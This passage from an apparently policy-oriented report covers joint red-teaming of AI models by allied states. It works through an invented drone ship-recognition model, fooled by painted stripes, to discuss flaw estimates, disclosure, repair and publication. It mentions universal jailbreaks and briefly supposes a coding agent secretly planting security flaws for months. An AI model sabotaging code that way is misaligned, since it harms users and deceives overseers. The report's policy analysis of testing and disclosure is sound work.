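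Dividing the work between teams causes the opposite error because it reduces the overlap. The American and British institutes concentrated on different areas in some of their tests of company models. Such a division could leave no overlap, and the formula would then give no answer. Mistakes in matching flaws also distort the estimate. If B and C describe three of their 12 shared flaws so differently that nobody recognises them as the same, the overlap falls to nine and the estimated total rises to 133.

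The estimate also doesn't show how serious the remaining flaws are. Forty trivial flaws might matter less than one pattern that hides every supply ship, so the teams should separately estimate how many serious flaws remain, if they have found enough serious ones to do so.

### The minimum record

Teams that want to compare or combine their results have to exchange more than a success rate. The table lists the minimum information they need to exchange in the ship-recognition case.

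| Subject | What each team must share | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Version | A fingerprint of the model's files, including any safeguards | The weights |
| Set-up | Settings, tools, type of access, hours worked and limits on each attempt | The location and design of its laboratory |
| Attacks | A code number and general type for each pattern | The pattern itself |
| Results | Attempts and successes for each pattern, runs left out and why, and the error rate without an attack | Most of the pictures |
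| Grading | The definition of success, who graded, and how often two graders agreed | The graders' names |
| Flaws | Enough detail for a neutral person to match the two lists | Full descriptions, from the other team |

Testers usually can't calculate a fingerprint for a commercial model that they reach over the internet. They would have to record the version name the company uses and the dates of the test, and ask the company whether it changed anything between those dates.

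State B can keep its exact attack patterns secret and still compare success rates with State C. If it also withholds the results for each pattern, nobody can check how much repeated attempts with the same pattern have widened the uncertainty interval. If B withholds its settings or its definition of success, the comparison fails, because nobody can tell whether a difference in success rates came from the model, the attackers or the test. In that case, the states should report their results separately and not combine them.

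Secrecy also makes errors harder to trace. The pilot teams found the cause of their different maths scores only by sharing code and reading answers together, which B and C might not be able to do with secret photographs. B and C could avoid some of this difficulty by first running the model on the same 100 public photographs. If the two set-ups give different labels, engineers can find the reason before anyone loads secret material.

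A neutral body could also protect secret attacks by running them all itself. In July 2026, NIST opened a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see, using common measures and scoring, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. In the ship case, B and C could each give sealed attacks to the control team, which would run them all on one set-up in A's laboratory. This would remove differences in settings and grading, but B and C would have to trust the control team not to reveal their patterns to A.

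Matching the lists of flaws requires the most disclosure. Giving each flaw a code from an agreed list and exchanging only fingerprints of the codes would not keep the flaws secret. With 16 types of ship, 15 wrong labels for each, 10 kinds of weather and 20 kinds of pattern, there are only 48,000 possible codes. An ordinary computer could calculate all their fingerprints in less than a second and so reveal every flaw the teams had listed. A person with clearance from both states could instead compare the full descriptions and report only that 12 match. If C refuses even this, the allies will know only that the two teams found between 40 and 70 different flaws, and will have no way to estimate how many remain.

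## Reporting the flaws, repairing them and deciding what to publish

Aspen Digital, the technology programme of an American think tank, wrote in 2026 that computer security is now limited by how fast people can confirm flaws, write repairs and install them, rather than by how fast they can find flaws. It gives the example of Project Glasswing, in which companies searched their own software with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and found more than ten thousand flaws, hundreds of them serious. Anthropic did not release the data behind these figures. A joint red team could produce a similar backlog, and several governments would have to agree on what to do about it.

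### From finding to repair

Suppose B's team in the invented ship-recognition case finds that painted stripes make the model classify a supply ship as a ferry. Another tester should repeat the attack with new pictures on the same version of the model, because the cause may be a fault in B's equipment. NCSC New Zealand's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* is a useful guide to what a report should contain. The agency asks for the affected versions, the likely impact, any demonstration, and whether the finder has already told the supplier or anyone else. A report on an AI model should also give the number of attempts and successes, because an attack may work only some of the time.

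The states then rate how serious the flaw is. Under its *Vulnerability disclosure policy*, GCA, a British government body, decides what to repair first based on impact, severity and how complex an attack would be. Allies may rate the same flaw differently. B might care most about its fishing boats and C about supply ships, while A, whose contractor has to do the work, has a reason to rate everything low. The highest rating from any state that flies the drones should therefore stand. To stop states from calling everything urgent, the agreement could let each raise only three ratings per test.

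The control team should report a flaw to A's defence ministry and the contractor on the same day. The contractor can start on a repair, but only the ministry can order crews to stop trusting a label. Such interim limits work best when narrow. If the stripes work only in low sun, when C's drones film a fifth of the ferries, restricting the order to low sun means C's crews have to check 60 ships a week instead of 300.

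The contractor could retrain the model on striped ships, or add a program that withholds the label when it detects stripes. Either repair may cause new mistakes, as happened when Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked more harmless requests. The team that found the flaw should do the retest, because it knows which variations nearly worked. It should try new patterns as well as the old ones, since a model can learn to recognise only the exact stripes in the report. If the original stripes now work on 2 of 40 passes, no more often than the model misidentifies an undisguised ship, but new patterns work on 10 of 40, the flaw is still there.

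Someone also has to correct the errors the model has already made. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a company discovering that its coding agent has been planting security flaws for nine months, after which nobody can tell which code is safe. The ship model's past labels are a smaller problem, but some of the ships labelled as ferries on the allies' shared map may be supply ships.

This timetable for the ship-recognition case is invented.

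| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | B's team reports the stripes to the control team |
| 2 | A's tester repeats the attack, and the control team confirms it |
| 3 | The states rate the flaw as severe. A's ministry and the contractor get the full report. Crews in all three states start checking ferries in low sun, and A sends the same instruction to any other state that has bought the drones |
| 10 | The contractor explains the cause and proposes a repair. A finishes rechecking recent "ferry" labels on the shared map |
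| 45 | The contractor delivers a retrained model |
| 65 | B's team finishes its retest, with old patterns, new patterns and ordinary ships |
| 70 | The states begin to install the new model. Each lifts its limit when its last drone has the update |
| 90 | The states close the finding, or a named minister in A accepts the remaining risk in writing. B sends A a draft public summary |
| 150 | A's last day to object to the summary |

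C's crews get their instruction on day 3, even though C is not allowed to see the stripes, because the three states agreed on a release marking for the instruction before the test. The time allowed for retraining is optimistic. If the new model fails on day 65, the limit should stay in force while the contractor tries again.

### When a state would rather keep the flaw

Stripes that fool A's model may also fool an enemy's, because different models often make the same mistakes, especially if they were trained on similar pictures. B's navy might therefore want to paint the stripes on its own supply ships and tell nobody, in case the enemy heard of the trick and repaired its model. A's crews would then go on trusting a label that B knew was unreliable.

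A state does not always have to choose between repairing a flaw and using it.

| Type of model | Who gets the repair | Can allies repair their copies and still use the flaw against an enemy? |
|---|---|---|
| The invented ship-recognition model | A, B, C and any other buyers A chooses | Yes, if the enemy's own model shares the flaw |
| Commercial model used over the internet | Normally every customer at once | Only if the enemy uses a different model with the same flaw, or the developer makes a separate version |
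| Open-weight model | Anyone who downloads the new version | Only against an enemy who doesn't download it |

The conflict is therefore mild for the ship model and severe for a general-purpose model that both sides use. An access agreement should require testers to report to the owner every flaw they find in its model, whatever else they hope to do with the flaw. B could still withhold one, but the control team would see in its logs that one of B's patterns had worked.

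Testers have withheld a flaw from a supplier before. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, overseen by a government-led board, examines the Chinese company's equipment for British telecoms networks. Its analysts found a flaw so severe that they did not tell the company, according to TechRound's *Vulnerability in Huawei Equipment GCHQ Discovers*. There was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Britain had less reason to trust Huawei than B has to trust an ally, so the case does little to justify withholding a flaw found in a joint test.

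### How the United States and Britain decide

Both governments have a formal procedure for deciding whether to tell a software company about a flaw or keep it for spying. The United States published the charter of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process in November 2017. Several agencies take part, and the NSA provides the secretariat. The Washington Times (2017) reported that they must review each withheld flaw after a year and issue an annual report.

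Britain followed a year later with the Equities Process of GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, describes three bodies: a panel of experts, a board that can include other departments, and an oversight committee. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's defensive arm, chairs the committee. By default, officials tell the supplier about a flaw unless they have a clear and overriding national security reason to keep it secret. They consider whether anyone can repair it, what intelligence it could provide, and how much it could harm Britain and its allies if left unrepaired.

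Outsiders can see little of how GCHQ decides which flaws to disclose. In 2019 the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, told Microsoft about BlueKeep, a flaw that let an attacker take complete control of some older Windows computers. Weaver (2019), in *The GCHQ's Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, suggests that GCHQ may have found the flaw and reported it at once, used it until an enemy noticed, or caught someone else using it. He thinks all three explanations would reflect well on the agency, but only the first would show that it gives up valuable flaws willingly.

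The Investigatory Powers Commissioner independently oversees Britain's equities process, and this oversight has had a legal basis since December 2022, according to *The Equities Process* from the Commissioner's office (IPCO). When inspectors first visited in 2019, they saw careful decisions about individual flaws but questioned whether GCHQ was assessing the combined risk, IPCO reported. The combined risk can be large. If an enemy has a 10% chance per year of discovering each withheld flaw (an invented figure), and the discoveries are independent, its chance of discovering at least one of ten within a year is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

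By 2018, the American and British processes for deciding whether to disclose flaws each exempted those shared by the other country, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process*. The U.S. government's earlier *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015) had expressly covered flaws disclosed by foreign allies, although a marking on the document barred foreigners from reading it. McDonald, a threat researcher at Core Security, calls the American exemption necessary because allies would otherwise be afraid to share what they know. A critic quoted in Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* worries about a related exception for flaws shared under nondisclosure agreements, because such agreements are reportedly very common.

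Canada is more flexible. CSE, its signals intelligence agency, lists as one factor whether an allied partner shared the flaw and has already assessed it under a similar process. This rule seems better, because an ally's assessment would not have considered which Canadian systems the flaw affects.

The exemptions also depend on one state clearly having found the flaw. In a joint test, B's tester might design the stripes and A's might run them through the model. Each government could then treat the flaw as one its ally had shared, and neither would review it. The access agreement should name the state that decides and give the others a right to be heard. For a flaw in A's model, the deciding state should normally be A.

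### Where these rules fit AI badly

CSE defines a vulnerability as a weakness that lets an unauthorised user access a system. An enemy captain who paints stripes on his deck never accesses the drone's computer, so on a literal reading the stripes would not count as a vulnerability, and officials could keep them secret without any review.

A bigger problem is that many AI flaws have no complete repair. According to the news site Bailiwick Express, GCHQ may keep a flaw secret because nobody can fix it or because the product is too poorly designed ever to be secure. This is reasonable for ordinary software, since publishing such a flaw helps attackers and the supplier can't act on it. Applying the same reasoning to AI could make secrecy the norm rather than the exception, even though users can reduce the risk without a repair. For example, drone crews can check ferries when the sun is low, and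 an office can stop letting a language model read email from strangers. Officials should therefore decide separately whether to tell the developer, warn users and publish the method.

Some flaws affect many models at once. A universal jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of requests, and similar wording may work on several companies' models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, noted in May that organisations that accept flaw reports had not yet decided whether to cover such findings, who should assess them and how long to keep them private when every customer is affected. It said that, without rules, the government institutes were setting the norms through what they chose to publish.

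Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes an American clearinghouse, which President Trump ordered in June, that uses AI to find software flaws and distribute repairs faster. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it with industry, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI finds in software, whereas a joint red team mostly finds flaws in the AI itself. Banerjee and Aarne propose a separate centre where American security agencies and frontier developers would exchange intelligence about threats to AI. Allies would need their own means of access to that centre.

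### Thurnherr's three categories

Testing bodies also have to decide what to tell one another about models that are working as intended. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, asks two questions about anything the British and American institutes might usefully share with the International Network. Could it include a company's proprietary information? Could it help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security if it leaked? If both answers are no, the institutes should share it. If either is yes, they should withhold it from the Network for now, though they might still share it with a trusted ally. The institutes should decide everything else case by case.

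The last column of the table applies her categories to the invented ship-recognition case.

| Thurnherr's advice | Her examples | What changes for a military model |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for testing and managing risk, definitions of an AI incident, testing software, lessons on running an institute | Mostly still safe, but B's program for generating deck patterns is both testing software and a weapon |
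| Decide case by case | Early research, forecasts of AI's abilities, detailed test methods, test results after a model's release | Results become more dangerous after release, because the drones are now in use |
| Withhold from the Network | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, weights, reports of break-ins at AI companies | B and C may need the results and access before they agree to fly the drones |

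Her framework suits civilian institutes well. She explains why they can exchange standards freely while being careful with unreleased models, and she takes seriously the risk that companies will stop cooperating if an institute discloses too much. She also warns that too much sharing could produce a "monoculture" in which every institute tests the same way, which would reduce the benefit of having several.

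Her approach has a serious gap for defence. The benefits she considers are consensus, trust and testing capacity, which leave out the needs of an ally whose crews already depend on the model. The list of flaws in the ship model would clearly be dangerous if it leaked, so under her second question it would be withheld from any wider group, including states that fly the drones. A defence version should also ask whether the recipient uses the system. If it does, the owner should at least explain how to use the model safely, and the debate should be about how much detail to add.

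Thurnherr treats results as less sensitive once a company has released its model, because competitors have less to gain from them, but an enemy has more to gain once the drones are flying. She acknowledges that her categories are broad and recommends dividing them further. The joint classification guide would do this for the ship case by separating the exact stripes from the conditions in which they work.

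### Secrecy and publication

A list of flaws helps attackers, and a list of flaws in an AI model can stay useful to them for years. Publishing a flaw helps them even after a repair is released, because users take time to install it. The WannaCry attack of 2017 crippled computers in more than 150 countries and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. It came two months after Microsoft had released a patch, an executive at the security company Trustwave told SecurityWeek.

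The same attack is also the best argument against keeping flaws secret. It exploited flaws that the NSA had kept for its own use until someone stole them, and it harmed hospitals in an allied country. Weaver writes that the NSA warned Microsoft only when it became clear that others had a copy. If it had warned Microsoft when it found the flaws, hospitals would have had longer to install the patch.

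Publication also lets outsiders check the work. An independent researcher might notice that the testers used only 20 patterns, or that the repair works only on the exact stripes in the report. Developers also have more reason to fix a flaw quickly when customers know about it. These benefits are larger for a commercial model, which thousands of organisations use and many researchers can examine, than for the ship-recognition model, which few outsiders can test.

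A compromise is to publish an edited version and give the full one to people with a reason to see it. The AI company xAI says in its safety framework that it may do this, giving unedited versions to vetted red teams or government agencies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the framework only 25% for information-sharing, partly because xAI says only that it "may" share. Allies could make a firmer commitment with a date. In the ship case, once every drone has the update, B could publish the type of flaw and the success rates before and after the repair, but keep the stripes secret for as long as they might fool another model.

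### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026, six governments promised to publish the non-sensitive findings of their AI evaluations in a standard format. They also agreed to create a public repository, which could include red-teaming procedures, testing tools and the results of stress tests. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories at that date:

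- governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway;
- companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia;
- research and civil society groups: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

The United States, Britain, Japan, Germany and China did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta and xAI. Canada was the only Five Eyes member to sign. The text remained open to others, and some of the governments that did not sign support parts of it. British prime minister Andy Burnham and Japanese prime minister Sanae Takaichi took part in the discussions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Burnham offered AISI's expertise. Takaichi called for more exchanges on assessing risk, but stressed that states could choose different ways to monitor models.

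Britain and the United States had also refused to sign a broader declaration at a Paris summit in February 2025. Britain complained that the declaration was not clear enough about global governance and did too little on national security, NBC Los Angeles' *U.S. and Britain snub international AI accord in Paris* reported. The 2026 text is more specific about testing, so that complaint explains the new absence less well.

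A standard format would make results easier to compare, since teams would have to state their settings and number of attempts. But Libnanews reports that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Governments will probably decide for themselves which findings are sensitive, so a defence ministry could sign the declaration in good faith and publish nothing. The declaration is therefore more useful for commercial models, where Canada could put ordinary results in the repository and send dangerous ones to Britain through their Five Eyes channel.

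### Exchanging results with rivals

Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) would share certain test results even with adversaries. In *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, they compare this to the Cold War practice of exchanging information about missile launches, which Russia continued after it invaded Ukraine. If a state has already disclosed that a model makes a certain mistake, its rival is more likely to believe that a later incident was an accident. The researchers argue that test results can show what a model does without revealing how engineers built it. Rivals could begin by watching a model in a controlled exercise, and exchange the testers' prompts only if they came to trust one another.

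In the ship-recognition case, A could tell a rival that its model sometimes mistakes wooden fishing boats for patrol craft in rough water. If one of A's drones later harassed a fishing boat, the rival would have a reason not to treat the incident as an attack. But the disclosure would also give A an excuse if it harassed the boat on purpose, and the rival could use fishing boats to set off false alarms. A should disclose only mistakes that are more likely to start a fight than to help an enemy win one, which would rule out disclosing the stripes.

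*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about research in general. Whether cooperation is safe depends on the area, and in particular on whether it would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. Work on how to report test results should pose little risk of any of these, whereas a joint attack on either side's military model would risk all three.

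### Judging whether a test led to repair

A government could show the public how far a joint test had led to repairs without describing any of the flaws. These figures for the ship-recognition case are invented.

| What happened to the serious flaws | Number |
|---|---|
| Repaired, and the team that found the flaw confirmed it | 7 |
| Repaired, according to the contractor, but not retested | 2 |
| Still open, with limits on use | 2 |
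| Still open, and a minister has accepted the risk | 1 |
| Total | 12 |

A's ministry might claim to have repaired nine of 12 flaws, or 75%, when only seven, or 58%, have passed a retest. The statement should also give the length of time that the remaining flaws have been open. If it gave only the average time for completed repairs, the contractor could improve the figure by leaving the hardest flaws unrepaired. It should include the original severity ratings from the team that found the flaws too, or the ministry could shorten the list by deciding that some were no longer serious.

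In Britain, a board with members from government and the telecoms industry published similar reports every year on the testing of equipment from Huawei, a foreign supplier. It had completed seven full years of work by the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) report. The reports included an assessment of the testers' competence. A security adviser at F-Secure suggested to SecurityWeek that governments publish how many flaws they disclose and how many they withhold, which would show whether disclosure really was the default.

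Outsiders can also look for signs of a repair. It usually requires a new version of the model, a contract to pay for it and new instructions for crews, and some of these leave public traces. If a ministry announces a successful test but the same version is still flying a year later with the same instructions, it probably repaired very little.
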